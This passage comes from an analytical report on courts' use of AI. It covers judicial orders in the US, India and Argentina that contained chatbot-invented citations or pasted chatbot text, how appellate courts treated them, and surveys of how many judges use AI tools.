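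Wingate (2025) then disclosed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. A docket lists the parties at the top, so the wrong names were easy to check. In response to a question about what litigants may do, Wingate also wrote that he had no rules on AI. He did not mention any AI policy for his own staff, so it is unclear whether the clerk broke one.

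Since then, a second clerk has had to review every draft independently before it goes to Wingate, and staff attach a printout of every cited case. The printouts would expose an invented case immediately, but the second clerk could find errors like the wrong parties or the four stray declarations only by comparing the draft with the file.

Both judges blamed a skipped review, in nearly the same words. Each wrote that his order "was a draft that should have never been docketed", and their descriptions of their usual review also match closely. The letters, dated one day apart, may therefore not be two independent accounts. Neither judge explained how a draft could reach the public docket without his approval or said whether he had read it first, although Grassley had asked Neals to describe his and his staff's review. If a judge read the draft and saw nothing wrong, human review failed, but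 if he never read it, the case tells us little about whether judges can catch such errors.

Neals issued a corrected opinion on August 19, which again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, as Grassley noted in his letter. An unchanged result is weak evidence that the errors were harmless, because a judge rewriting an opinion has already announced the outcome, and the first draft may influence the second. Wingate had called his mistakes "clerical", and he later explained that he meant a failure to confirm certain information, as opposed to errors in the legal reasoning. That is a generous description of an order that referred to declarations by people with no connection to the case.

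Grassley wrongly complained that the corrected CorMedix opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals had added a footnote acknowledging that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but readers could not tell from that sentence that the draft contained false quotations or that ChatGPT was involved. Both judges removed the faulty versions from the public docket so that nobody would cite them by mistake. Outsiders can still compare the versions only because lawyers had attached the originals to their own filings.

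### A lawyer's draft that became a Georgia order

A court order can also pick up false citations from a party's filing. Nimat Shahid moved to Texas after separating from her husband, who obtained a Georgia divorce in July 2022 after notifying her only by publication. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not made a reasonable effort to find her. The trial judge refused, in an order that cited two cases that do not exist.

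In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) wrote for the Court of Appeals of Georgia that the order appeared to be the work of the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch. American judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted. Lynch had cited the order's two cases in an earlier filing, so they most likely passed from that filing into her draft, which the trial judge then signed. Watkins suspected generative AI but made no finding on who or what had inserted the cases, so a chatbot may not have been involved. Review failed either way, since the order cited no other authorities and a search for the two case names would have exposed both as invented.

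Shahid found the problem herself and raised it when she applied for permission to appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia granted permission on July 18, 2024 (*Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024). Almost a year later it cancelled the trial judge's order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed.

Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law and do not review findings that depend on evidence. Watkins held that the two invented cases overcame this presumption. If the order had cited two real but irrelevant cases instead, it would have been no better reasoned, but Shahid might well have lost her appeal.

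Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, came close to making the same mistake in California while serving as a special master, someone a court appoints to handle part of a case. According to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025), he believed the false citations in a law firm's filing were real and "almost" put them in an order. He then noticed that he could not verify some of them. Human review worked here, though Wilner was troubled by how close he had come.

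### The four rulings cited in Vijayawada

In Vijayawada, in southern India, a trial judge consulted an AI tool while handling a land dispute. A higher court had ordered an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects property on a court's behalf, to work with a surveyor to find out whether the disputed land lay within a plot that one of the defendants had bought in 1989. The defendants asked the judge to strike out the commissioner's report, alleging that he had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not used a surveyor. On August 19, 2025, she refused, saying they could challenge the report at trial. She cited four rulings, each with a reference to a series of Supreme Court law reports. One reference gave the year as 1071, perhaps a slip for 1971.

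The defendants could not find any of the four rulings, either by reference or by the parties' names, and went to the Andhra Pradesh High Court. When a court relies on false cases, it is often unclear whether the judge or a lawyer introduced them, but the High Court's order in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026) shows that here it was the trial judge. The High Court had asked her for a report on the citations. She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had included the rulings it displayed because she believed they were genuine. She searched law journals and official databases only after the High Court's request, and found nothing. She wrote that she had not intended to mislead anyone and would be more careful in future.

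The High Court accepted her explanation and upheld her order on January 21, 2026. It held that citing a non-existent ruling does not invalidate an order if the judge states the law correctly and applies it properly to the facts. The order would have been invalid if the invented ruling had led her to apply the wrong law. The court then checked her reasoning against two genuine Supreme Court decisions on commissioners' reports and found it sound.

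This approach spares the parties a second hearing over a mistake that made no difference. But it depends on a higher court redoing the legal research, which happens only if someone challenges the order. It also gives a judge little reason to check a citation when she is confident of the rule.

Five weeks later the Supreme Court of India, in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), took a much harsher view. It was concerned with how the decision was made, not with the result. On February 27 the two judges declared that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct that would have legal consequences. They barred the trial court from relying on the commissioner's report for the time being. They also asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates advocates, to respond, and appointed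 the senior lawyer Shyam Divan to assist the court.

At a later hearing, the judges asked the Bar Council to set up an expert committee on fake judgments. They made the request orally and issued no formal order, according to Yadav's *Supreme Court and AI*. Divan suggested starting from a white paper on AI by the court's own research centre, according to Newswav's *Supreme Court asks BCI to form expert panel*. The judges also asked who is responsible when a judge's own research produces the false cases, Live Law reported. The Vijayawada order had raised the same question, which a regulator of advocates is not well placed to answer.

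### An insolvency order that survived an appeal

The same two judges of the Supreme Court of India soon reviewed another such order. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had asked the National Company Law Tribunal to open insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed a loan that another company failed to repay. RawLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside NCLT and NCLAT Orders* dates the tribunal's order to August 28, 2024. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr*, decided on July 2, 2026, the judges found that the tribunal had relied on AI-generated precedents that do not exist, and said this had happened "yet again".

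The tribunal's order had already been through one appeal. The appellate tribunal did not notice the false precedents either, according to Bar and Bench. Appeal judges can miss even an error as crude as a nonexistent case because they have little reason to look up an authority that both sides treat as genuine, and they may assume that the first court has already checked it.

The Supreme Court set aside both rulings and sent the case back for a fresh decision, preferably within two weeks. Unlike the Andhra Pradesh High Court, it did not ask whether the law was right despite the fake precedents. A ruling based on such precedents is "no decision in the eyes of law", as quoted in the IANS report *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026). Press reports do not make clear whether a lawyer or the tribunal introduced the precedents. The judges criticized the tribunal for relying on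 them but told the Bar Council to examine lawyers' conduct.

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. and Another* (2026), the Supreme Court of India also announced that courts would adopt AI with "a human in the loop at every stage". The insolvency case had human decision-makers at every stage, but two tribunals in succession let the false precedents through.

### Who caught the errors, and how long it took

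| Order | How false material got in | Check that failed or did not happen | Who noticed | Time until withdrawal or court action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neals, New Jersey | Intern used ChatGPT despite a ban | Chambers review skipped | Defendants' lawyers | 23 days |
| Wingate, Mississippi | Clerk used Perplexity | Chambers review skipped | Defendants | 3 days |
| Shahid, Georgia | Apparently from a lawyer's draft; AI suspected | Judge signed without finding the false cases | The wife, who had lost | Over 11 months from permission to appeal |
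| Vijayawada, India | Judge used an AI tool | Judge did not look up the rulings | Defendants, who had lost | About 6 months, to the Supreme Court's interim order |
| Company tribunal, India | AI-generated; who introduced it is unclear | Tribunal and appellate tribunal both missed it | Supreme Court made the finding | 22 months |

How long each order stood depended mostly on who could undo it. Neals and Wingate could withdraw their own orders as soon as someone complained, and they did so within a day or a few days. In the Georgia and Indian cases, the losing party had to persuade a higher court. Shahid pointed out the two false cases by the end of July 2024, but the order stood until June 2025. An order remains in effect during such a delay, and even Wingate's suspended a state law for three days.

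In the first four cases, the party that noticed the errors had lost, at least for the moment. We would expect this, because the winner has no reason to look for faults in a favourable order. Detection therefore depended on the losing side having the time and skill to look up citations. CorMedix had a large law firm, but a tenant without a lawyer or a prisoner refused bail would be much less likely to check, and might assume that a judge's citations are correct.

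### What happened to the judges

No public report shows formal discipline against any judge or tribunal member in the table. Neals and Wingate wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the conduct of the intern and the clerk. In Georgia, Lynch paid a penalty, while Watkins wrote only that the appeals court was "troubled" by the false cases in the trial judge's order. In a speech published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley argued that judges should not be able to excuse a faulty order by blaming a clerk, since lawyers cannot excuse a faulty brief by blaming a paralegal.

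The argument is persuasive about responsibility, since the judge's authority gives the order its force. But penalties would improve checking only if judges know what to look for and have time to check. Penalties might also make judges less willing to admit what happened. The Vijayawada judge told the High Court plainly that she had used an AI tool. Without her statement, no one could be sure that the false cases did not come from a lawyer. A judge who expected to lose her post might have written a vaguer report.

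India's Supreme Court has not said clearly what consequences judges should face for relying on fake precedents. In February 2026 it said that basing a decision on fake judgments was misconduct. In July it used that word only for advocates and called judges' reliance on such precedents a "serious lapse", according to Mittal (2026), in *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*.

New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill in November 2026 that would make "fabricated legal authority" in a judge's order a form of misconduct. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how much the judge was to blame, whether the fabrication affected the outcome and whether to impose a sanction. Hinchey says it would be the first such law in the country, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026).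 The article also mentions an Oklahoma judge who admitted issuing AI-generated citations to nonexistent cases.

The newspaper suggests that the bill would cover situations like those of Neals and Wingate, but it probably would not if "fabricated authority" means only statutes and cases that do not exist. Neals cited real cases but misreported them, and Wingate's most striking errors were about people and evidence. A judge who let a chatbot leave out a party's best argument would not have fabricated any authority.

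### Why invented citations dominate the known cases

Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation, and if nothing comes up, the judge has no good defense. The false material in the two American federal orders was harder to find but still easy to prove, because the lawyers could compare the opinion with the document it misquoted.

Other errors don't contradict any document. Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot to summarize a tenant's 30-page submission, and the summary describes her complaint about damp in detail but omits her argument that the landlord missed a deadline. The judge rules against her without mentioning the deadline. Every sentence in the ruling is true and every citation is real. The tenant may notice the omission, but judges also leave out arguments they find weak, so she can't tell whether a chatbot was involved. A slanted summary, which includes both sides' points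 but makes one side's sound stronger, is even harder to detect.

The known cases are therefore a selected sample, and a little arithmetic shows how misleading it could be. Let s be the share of faulty AI-assisted orders whose fault is an invented citation, p the chance that such a fault becomes public, and q the chance that any other fault does. The share of publicly known cases that involve invented citations is then

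s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × q)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30% and q is 0.1%. If invented citations are only 10% of all faults, they will still make up about 97% of the known cases. If they are 90% of all faults, they will make up more than 99.9%. Either way, a list of a dozen known cases would probably contain nothing but invented citations, so we could not use it to tell which share is correct. These values of p and q are guesses, but the conclusion depends only on p being much larger than q.

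The true value of p is also unknown and may be low even for invented citations. An expert quoted in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* predicts that many courts will miss such errors. The company tribunal's order went through an appeal with its false precedents intact.

Successes of human review also rarely become public. If a clerk deletes a false case from a draft, the published order shows no trace of it. Neals may be right that his usual review catches such errors, and other chambers may have stopped ten or a thousand bad drafts for each one that got out. We know about Wilner's near miss only because he chose to describe it. So we can't calculate a failure rate for judges from the known failures, just as we can't calculate the risk of flying from a list of plane crashes without knowing the number of flights.

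These cases show that invented law can get past a judge with full power to reject it, and past an appeal, but they are poor evidence of which mistakes are most common. They don't show that fake citations are the main danger of chatbots in court, or that a tool that checks every citation would make the practice safe. To find the other errors, researchers would have to pick rulings at random, whether or not anyone had complained, and compare each one with the full case file and a record of what the judge or clerk had asked the chatbot.

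## What reviewing courts decided about judges' use of AI

A reviewing court can look up a cited case to check whether it exists, but when the law is real, the court has much less evidence of whether the judge supervised the chatbot that helped write the ruling. It has the ruling and the case file, but normally no record of what the judge typed, what the chatbot answered or how much of the answer the judge read. Colombia's Constitutional Court considered the question of supervision in 2024, in the case of a judge who had included his questions in his ruling. Two Argentine courts later considered it in the case of a judge who had disclosed nothing, and they reached opposite conclusions about the same robbery conviction.

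### Colombia asks whether the judge decided first

The Constitutional Court selected Padilla's ruling on the autistic boy's medical fees for review because he had used ChatGPT. In judgment T-323 of 2024, it held that he had not violated due process, mainly because he had reached a decision and given reasons for it before he consulted the chatbot. In the court's view, ChatGPT had therefore not replaced him. *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) summarizes the judgment as saying that a decision without a human judge's own assessment would have been invalid, and that a chatbot's answers are not a source of law.

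The court told judges who use these tools to say so, show where the output appears in the ruling, verify that output, protect personal data and keep the reasoning their own. It also asked the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers Colombia's courts, to issue guidance on generative AI.

The timing test is sensible, but the order of the text in Padilla's judgment is weak evidence of when he decided. The test also depends on judges disclosing their chatbot use, as Padilla did. If he had deleted the four questions and answers, the court would have had no record of that use to review.

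### A chatbot's line in a robbery conviction

On November 17, 2023, someone broke a window of an apartment in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, and stole 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. Police collected security footage from three nearby addresses. An officer who watched it said he recognized Raúl Payalef. A forensic expert then compared the images with photographs of Payalef, his clothes and a grey Renault Clio. He could not make a full technical comparison, but he found the man on the footage very similar to Payalef. Defence witnesses said Payalef was working elsewhere that day.

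Payalef's lawyer objected that he had never been able to check the official records of how police extracted the footage, and that the expert's report was dated later than the examination date the defence had been given. He also thought a resemblance proved little in a town where many people share Payalef's Mapuche descent. The prosecutors never played the footage at the trial.

The judge, Carlos Richeri, announced a guilty verdict in court and issued his written reasons on June 4, 2025, with a sentence of two years and six months in prison. In Part IV of the ruling, he rejected the lawyer's objections to the footage and the report. A line in Spanish that he had evidently not meant to publish appeared directly above that part's heading: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

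Two months earlier, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had already adopted rules on this in its *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025). The rules let judges and staff use generative AI for ideas and drafts, but people must supervise the output before and after using it, trained professionals must review all of it before it enters a case, and nobody may delegate a decision to AI. The rules do not expressly require judges to disclose or log their use of AI, and they set no penalty.

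### Why the appeal chamber annulled the conviction

Payalef's lawyer did not complain about AI in his appeal. The three appeal judges noticed the line when they read Part IV to see how Richeri had answered the objections. On October 15, 2025, they annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge. The judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, in *PROVINCIA DEL CHUBUT c/ P.R.A* (2025), wrote separate opinions, but their argument rests on four shared premises:

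1. Chubut's constitution requires judges to give logical and legal reasons, and its code of criminal procedure does not accept bare assertions in their place.
2. A convicted person has a right to have a second court review the conviction, and can use that right only by attacking the first judge's reasons.
3. The law assigns each case to a particular judge, who may not hand the decision to anyone else.
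4. A chatbot had produced at least some of the text that disposed of the objections to two central pieces of evidence. Nobody but Richeri knew which chatbot it was, what he had asked or what sources lay behind the answer.

They concluded that Part IV could not count as a judge's reasons, and that without it the conviction had no adequate basis.

Judge Martín Zacchino accepted that the line alone was not enough, because the directives allow judges to use AI. He considered re-editing a text harmless, but removing the citations less so, since readers can no longer check whether the sources exist or support the point. He took "copy and paste" as proof that some of the text came from the chatbot, but could not tell how much. Judge Hernán Dal Verme wrote that the court could not know whether Richeri had wanted better prose or had delegated the decision outright. He also asked whether the chatbot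 had information about Payalef's earlier convictions, which could have biased its answer about the evidence.

None of the three definitely found that Richeri had delegated the decision. Judge Carina Estefanía called it probable, and Dal Verme left the matter to the province's highest court. There is also a fairly innocent explanation. Richeri began the ruling by promising simple language so that the accused could follow how he reached his decision. A judge with that aim might well write a section himself and then ask a chatbot to simplify it and remove the citations.

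The chamber could have answered the lawyer's objections itself and left the rest of the ruling in place. Zacchino and Dal Verme rejected this option because their answer would have been the first valid one, and Payalef would have lost his right to have a second court review it.

### How much the line proved

The line is good evidence that Richeri did not read the final text carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges do not read 20% of the passages they paste from a chatbot, and that a line like this remains in 1 in 20 unread passages but only 1 in 1,000 carefully read ones. If a passage contains such a line, the chance that the judge did not read it is then about 93%, up from 20%.

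The line is a much weaker sign of who decided that the evidence was valid, which was the question that troubled the chamber most. A judge who wrote Part IV and had a chatbot polish it could leave the line in as easily as a judge who asked the chatbot for the answer. The absence of such a line is little reassurance either, since with the same numbers it lowers the chance that the judge did not read the passage only from 20% to about 19%. Estefanía acknowledged that without the line the chamber would never have discovered that Richeri had used AI.

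The main difficulty with the annulment is that if a ruling is valid only when others can trace how the judge produced it, very few rulings are safe. Courts will annul the ones in which the judge forgot to delete signs of AI use, while a judge who delegates everything and proofreads well will avoid annulment. Many rulings may also be at stake. In the neighbouring province of Río Negro, the administrative courts prepared 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, according to BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026). Those courts may keep better records than Richeri did, but under the chamber's approach the validity of each ruling could depend on those records.

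Clerks raise the same problem, because judges usually sign clerks' drafts without recording who wrote which paragraph. Giammalva Bonfigli points out that nobody seriously thinks this deprives a defendant of the judge the law assigned. The article notes that a clerk, unlike a chatbot, answers to the court, knows the file and works under a judge who can supervise. But clerks also make mistakes, some judges sign without reading, and a careful judge could check a chatbot's draft thoroughly. The article concludes that the differences matter because they make it easier to verify that the judge exercised control, and that courts should ask for this to be verified whether a clerk or a chatbot wrote the draft.

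### Why the Superior Tribunal reversed the annulment

The prosecutors took the annulment to Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, which reversed it on March 13, 2026, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Accounts of the case often leave out this reversal. All five judges who signed the decision had taken part in adopting the AI directives eleven months earlier.

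The judges began with the code of criminal procedure, which allows a court to annul a ruling only if a fault substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. They reasoned that uncertainty about how a judge prepared a ruling does neither. They also reasoned that an appeal examines the reasons a judge has published, while deliberation is secret and includes reading, academic exchanges and support tools, "technological or not". In their view, judges would be less independent if they had to account for everything they had consulted or discarded. They concluded that the chamber should have accepted that the reasons in the ruling were Richeri's and considered whether those reasons were good.

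The Superior Tribunal's third premise was that judges must obey the directives as a duty of office, but that the directives add no grounds for annulling a ruling to those already in the code. A judge who breaks them may have violated his official duties, but his ruling can still stand.

A criminal appeal chamber in Morón, Buenos Aires province, took a similar approach to a lawyer who had left fragments of a chatbot conversation in an appeal. Diario Judicial (2026) reported in August that the chamber found AI use was not in itself a ground for nullity, and that the consequences depended on the quality of the lawyer's arguments and whether anyone was harmed.

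The Superior Tribunal's approach has the advantage that a defendant can attack bad reasons without proving where they came from. Part IV was suitable for this kind of review because another court can decide from the file whether missing extraction records should exclude footage. Zacchino had already found an error in this way, noting in a footnote that Part IV described the footage as "presented and reproduced" although nobody had played it at the trial. A court that reads only the stated reasons can catch that mistake whether it came from Richeri or from the chatbot.

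### Where review of stated reasons falls short

The approach works less well when the law leaves the judge a choice. Richeri had to decide whether to believe the officer who recognized Payalef or the witnesses who placed him elsewhere, and he had to choose a sentence within a range. Reviewing courts defer to the first judge on such matters, partly because that judge heard the witnesses and weighed their testimony. If a chatbot weighed it instead, much of the justification for deference disappears, but the published reasons might look the same. The stray line appeared above the section on admissibility, and it is not publicly known whether Richeri used a chatbot for other parts.

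The Superior Tribunal also insisted that human control must be "real, critical" and come before the ruling, but its decision gives defendants almost no way to enforce this. To have the ruling annulled for lack of control, Payalef would have to show concrete harm, and the best evidence might be in a conversation he has no right to see. If the chatbot had mentioned his earlier convictions as a reason to trust the footage, for example, only Richeri would know. Judges can still be disciplined, which might deter others but would not give Payalef a new hearing. India's Supreme Court was readier to look beyond the result when it called reliance on fake judgments misconduct, but that reliance can be seen in the text of a decision.

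Secrecy matters because judges should be able to test ideas without having to defend each one later. A full chatbot log could expose a judge's passing doubts to the parties. But the judge could disclose that he used a chatbot on a contested point, and for what task, without revealing much of his deliberation. The Superior Tribunal did not consider this limited disclosure separately.

In 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because it appeared to be largely the work of AI. The decision is a limited precedent for judges, because an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. They agreed to have that person settle their dispute and can reasonably object if someone or something else did. Quebec courts also may not reconsider an award's merits when asked to annul it. The Superior Tribunal could tell Payalef to challenge the reasons themselves on appeal, but the losing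 side in an arbitration generally can't do that. It therefore has a stronger claim to have a court examine the process.

### What happened after the case went back

The Superior Tribunal sent the case back to the Esquel chamber without upholding the conviction on its merits. Three judges who had not taken part in the annulment were to decide the defence's original complaints. They had to follow the Superior Tribunal's view of AI and could consider only the points the defence had raised. When the case went back, more than nine months had passed since the written ruling, and no appeal court had yet decided whether the evidence supported Richeri's guilty verdict.

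The reversal also took away an advantage for Payalef. When the first panel ordered a new trial, it barred the prosecutors from playing footage there that they had left out of the first trial. A second judge would have had to decide the case without seeing that footage, and might have acquitted. The new panel could still find that the officer's description of unseen footage was too weak to support a conviction. It does not appear to have published a decision, so the final outcome of the best-known case on this question remains unknown.

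It is also unclear how the complaint about Richeri ended. The first panel had sent the file to the Superior Tribunal, which supervises the province's judges, to examine his conduct. According to an update in Giammalva Bonfigli's July 2026 article, the referral was still open. Guajardo (2026) reported in *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso* that Richeri was still sentencing defendants on September 17, 2026, so he had not been removed from office by then, though he may have received a milder sanction.

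### Whether a court could check supervision directly

The two Argentine approaches lead to different outcomes in fewer cases than their wording suggests. The table applies them to five hypothetical rulings on a decisive point, assuming the judge discloses nothing and someone appeals.

| How the judge produced the ruling | Esquel chamber's approach | Superior Tribunal's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Judge decides, chatbot polishes, no trace | Stands | Stands |
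| Judge decides, chatbot polishes, stray line remains | Probably annulled | Stands |
| Chatbot decides, reasons look sound, no trace | Stands | Stands |
| Chatbot decides, reasons look sound, stray line remains | Annulled | Stands |
| Chatbot decides, reasons are plainly wrong, no trace | Open to reversal on ordinary grounds | Open to reversal on ordinary grounds |

Neither approach distinguishes the first ruling from the third, although the judge decided the first and a chatbot decided the third. The chamber's approach annuls a ruling only when a trace survives, so it would probably annul the second as well as the fourth. The Superior Tribunal avoids the mistake of annulling the second ruling by letting both stand.

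A court that finds a trace of AI use could ask the judge what happened. The Andhra Pradesh High Court did so in the Vijayawada land dispute, and the trial judge's report established where the false citations came from. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel listed what it did not know about Richeri's use of the chatbot, but its decision does not mention asking him for an explanation. A short statement of the tool, the prompt and the text he had before he used it might have shown whether he used the chatbot to edit his work or delegated the work to it. He would have had an interest in calling it editing, so the court would also have needed the chat log or an earlier draft to test his answer.

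This is close to Giammalva Bonfigli's proposal that judges may use drafts from any source if others can verify that the judges exercised critical control over them. Under the Superior Tribunal's decision, however, a judge does not have to provide that verification. Requiring it would mean limiting the judge's right to keep silent about tools, at least when an appeal court has specific grounds for suspicion.

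Routinely labelling AI-assisted documents would help a little. In October 2026, El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (2026) reported that another Argentine province, La Pampa, had adopted a protocol requiring judges and officials to identify documents they prepare with AI. If Richeri's ruling had carried such a label, Payalef's lawyer would have known about the chatbot from the start and could have raised it in his appeal. But he still would not have known whether Richeri had asked it to shorten his own reasoning or to find a reason to reject the defence's objections.

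## Surveys of how many judges use AI and for what

In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University emailed a survey about AI to 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied. They chose the judges at random from a list of 1,738, taking the same share from bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reported that 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so daily or weekly.

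The survey listed twelve products and asked how often the judge used each one at work, from "daily" to "never". A judge who had tried a product once and ticked "rarely" counts towards the 62%. PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026) applied the 62% to all federal judges and described legal research as the primary use for 30%, although judges could tick as many tasks as they liked. Research was the most common task, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. When the researchers combined reviewing with related tasks such as summarising and preparing timelines, the total was 31.8%, slightly more than research.

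In the same list of tasks, 51% of the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of them had just reported using one of the twelve products, three of them weekly. The share of judges who use AI is 62% by the question about products and 49% by the question about tasks. The survey did not define AI, and some judges may not count an AI feature inside a familiar legal database.

Few judges reported using AI for the core of their work. Of the 110 who answered the question on tasks, two said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, five to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions". The survey had no follow-up question about what kind of decisions the last two meant.

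### What 112 replies can support

The survey's main strength is its random sample. As far as Linna knows, it is the first random-sample survey of federal judges' use of AI, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). With 112 replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance in which judges were selected, not for any difference between those who replied and the 390 who did not.

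The share of users among the 502 would be 14% if none of those 390 judges used AI and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but even a moderate difference between respondents and nonrespondents matters. If 40% of the nonrespondents used AI, the true figure would be 45%, and most federal judges would not be users.

Bankruptcy judges replied most often (34%) and appeals judges least (12%, or six people). Weighting each group by its real size changes the estimate only from 62% to 63%, but weighting can't correct for differences within each group between judges who replied and those who didn't.

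The direction of those differences is unclear. Judges who were enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer. But the survey went out about six weeks after Neals and Wingate had explained their faulty orders to the Senate, and it collected email addresses, although it promised confidentiality. One judge commented that they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations. A judge who felt that way and had used ChatGPT carelessly would have had good reason to ignore the survey or tick "never".

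### Colombia, Brazil and UNESCO's network

*Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) analyses three 2024 surveys of judges and judicial staff in Colombia. The largest, run by the council that administers the courts, asked whether people had used an AI tool that made their work easier or faster. Of 3,152 respondents, 29% said yes. Someone who had tried a chatbot and found it useless could truthfully answer no, but would count as a user in the Northwestern survey. The study's English version, *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025), reports that the council sent the survey to all judicial staff, so only about 8% replied.

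The other two surveys covered people who had volunteered for a 50-hour course on AI in the courts. At the start, 26% of 1,391 respondents had used chatbots at work, compared with 44% of 824 at the end. The course may well have encouraged some of them, but there were about 367 users before and 361 after. The whole increase in the percentage could in principle have come from non-users dropping out or skipping the second survey, and the researchers could not match individual answers to rule this out.

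Gutiérrez and Peralta also summarize earlier surveys by Brazil's National Council of Justice and by UNESCO. The UNESCO survey is now mainly of historical interest. It reached judges, prosecutors, lawyers and researchers in UNESCO's own network a year after ChatGPT's release, and half of them were in Latin America and the Caribbean.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Response rate | Reported use at work |
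|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 96 countries | Late 2023 | 563 judges, lawyers and others | Unknown | 38% generative AI |
| Colombia, start of course | February–March 2024 | 1,391 judges and staff | 99% of those enrolled | 34% any AI, 26% chatbots |
| Brazil | May–June 2024 | 1,681 judges, 16,844 staff | 9% and 6% | About 50% had used or tried generative AI |
| Colombia, judicial council | July 2024 | 3,152 judges and staff | About 8% | 29% any helpful AI tool |
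| US federal courts | December 2025 | 112 judges | 22% | 62% at least one listed tool |

The percentages in the last column do not form a trend, because the surveys asked different people different questions. About 70% of respondents to the Colombian council's survey, for instance, were neither judges nor magistrates. The Latin American figures are also old for a fast-moving subject. Colombia's courts gave all their staff access to Microsoft's Copilot in early 2025, after all three surveys there.

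Judges in England and Wales now have access to Copilot too, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), but that does not show how many use it. A focus group described by the law firm Burges Salmon included 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. That group is too small and too senior to estimate the percentage of judges who use AI. Court records can be more informative. For example, the administrative courts of Río Negro counted AI-assisted rulings instead of people.

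### Chatbots and legal research products

The American figure of 62% covers AI legal research tools as well as general-purpose chatbots. The most common product was the AI research tool in Westlaw, a legal database, which 38% of judges had used at least once, compared with 29% for ChatGPT. The gap was wider for regular use, with 25% using the Westlaw tool at least monthly and 12% using ChatGPT that often. No judge reported using ChatGPT every day.

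ChatGPT was by far the most popular tool in Colombia and Brazil. Of the Colombians on the course who listed their uses, 59% used chatbots to search for case law, a task American judges more often do in a legal database. About 79% of AI users on the course relied on free versions, which raises the confidentiality problem that Judge Howard described in *Ross*. In the council's own survey, that share was 42%.

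One judge wanted the AI tools in Lexis or Westlaw, telling the Northwestern researchers, "I can trust them to find real cases". That is a fair reason to prefer them to chatbots, which can invent cases. After finishing a legal memo, another judge's clerk was curious and asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. But the Lexis and Westlaw tools can still misdescribe a real case. Gutiérrez and Peralta cite tests in which earlier versions gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time, compared with over half for GPT-4. These rates are probably out of date because the products have since changed, but judges who trust a tool because its cases exist may be less inclined to read them.

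### Tasks that judges rule out

In October and November 2025, researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges from ten states for an hour each. All 13 used generative AI, but the researchers had chosen them as early adopters, so the sample can't show how common AI use is among judges in general. The judges all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders", according to the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*.

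The judges in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* mostly used AI for speeches, training events and meeting notes. Some also used it to summarise filings or draft opinions, though they drafted only after deciding the case themselves. Several avoided AI for legal research because checking the answers took as much time as the tool saved. That seems to conflict with the Northwestern survey, where research was the most common single task. The most likely explanation is that the two groups used different products, since a Westlaw answer links to the ruling it cites and a judge can check it in a minute or two.

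Many judges in the Northwestern survey also forbid their staff to use AI to draft orders or do legal analysis. A third permit AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibit it, 18% discourage it and 24% have no official policy. These categories don't reliably show what a judge allows. One judge who "formally prohibits" AI lets clerks research with Westlaw's AI, while another who permits and encourages AI firmly forbids using it to write any part of an order. Over 45% of judges said their court administration had offered no AI training, and another 16% were unsure whether it had.

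### What judges don't know about their staff

Judges reported slightly more AI use by their staff than by themselves, with 40% saying that others in chambers used it for legal research. The real figure is probably higher, because judges may not know about all of their staff's AI use. The question offered "They don't use AI in their work" as an answer but not "I don't know", which one judge wrote in. Before the CorMedix opinion came out, for example, Judge Neals could have honestly answered that his staff didn't use AI, although an intern had used ChatGPT despite a ban.

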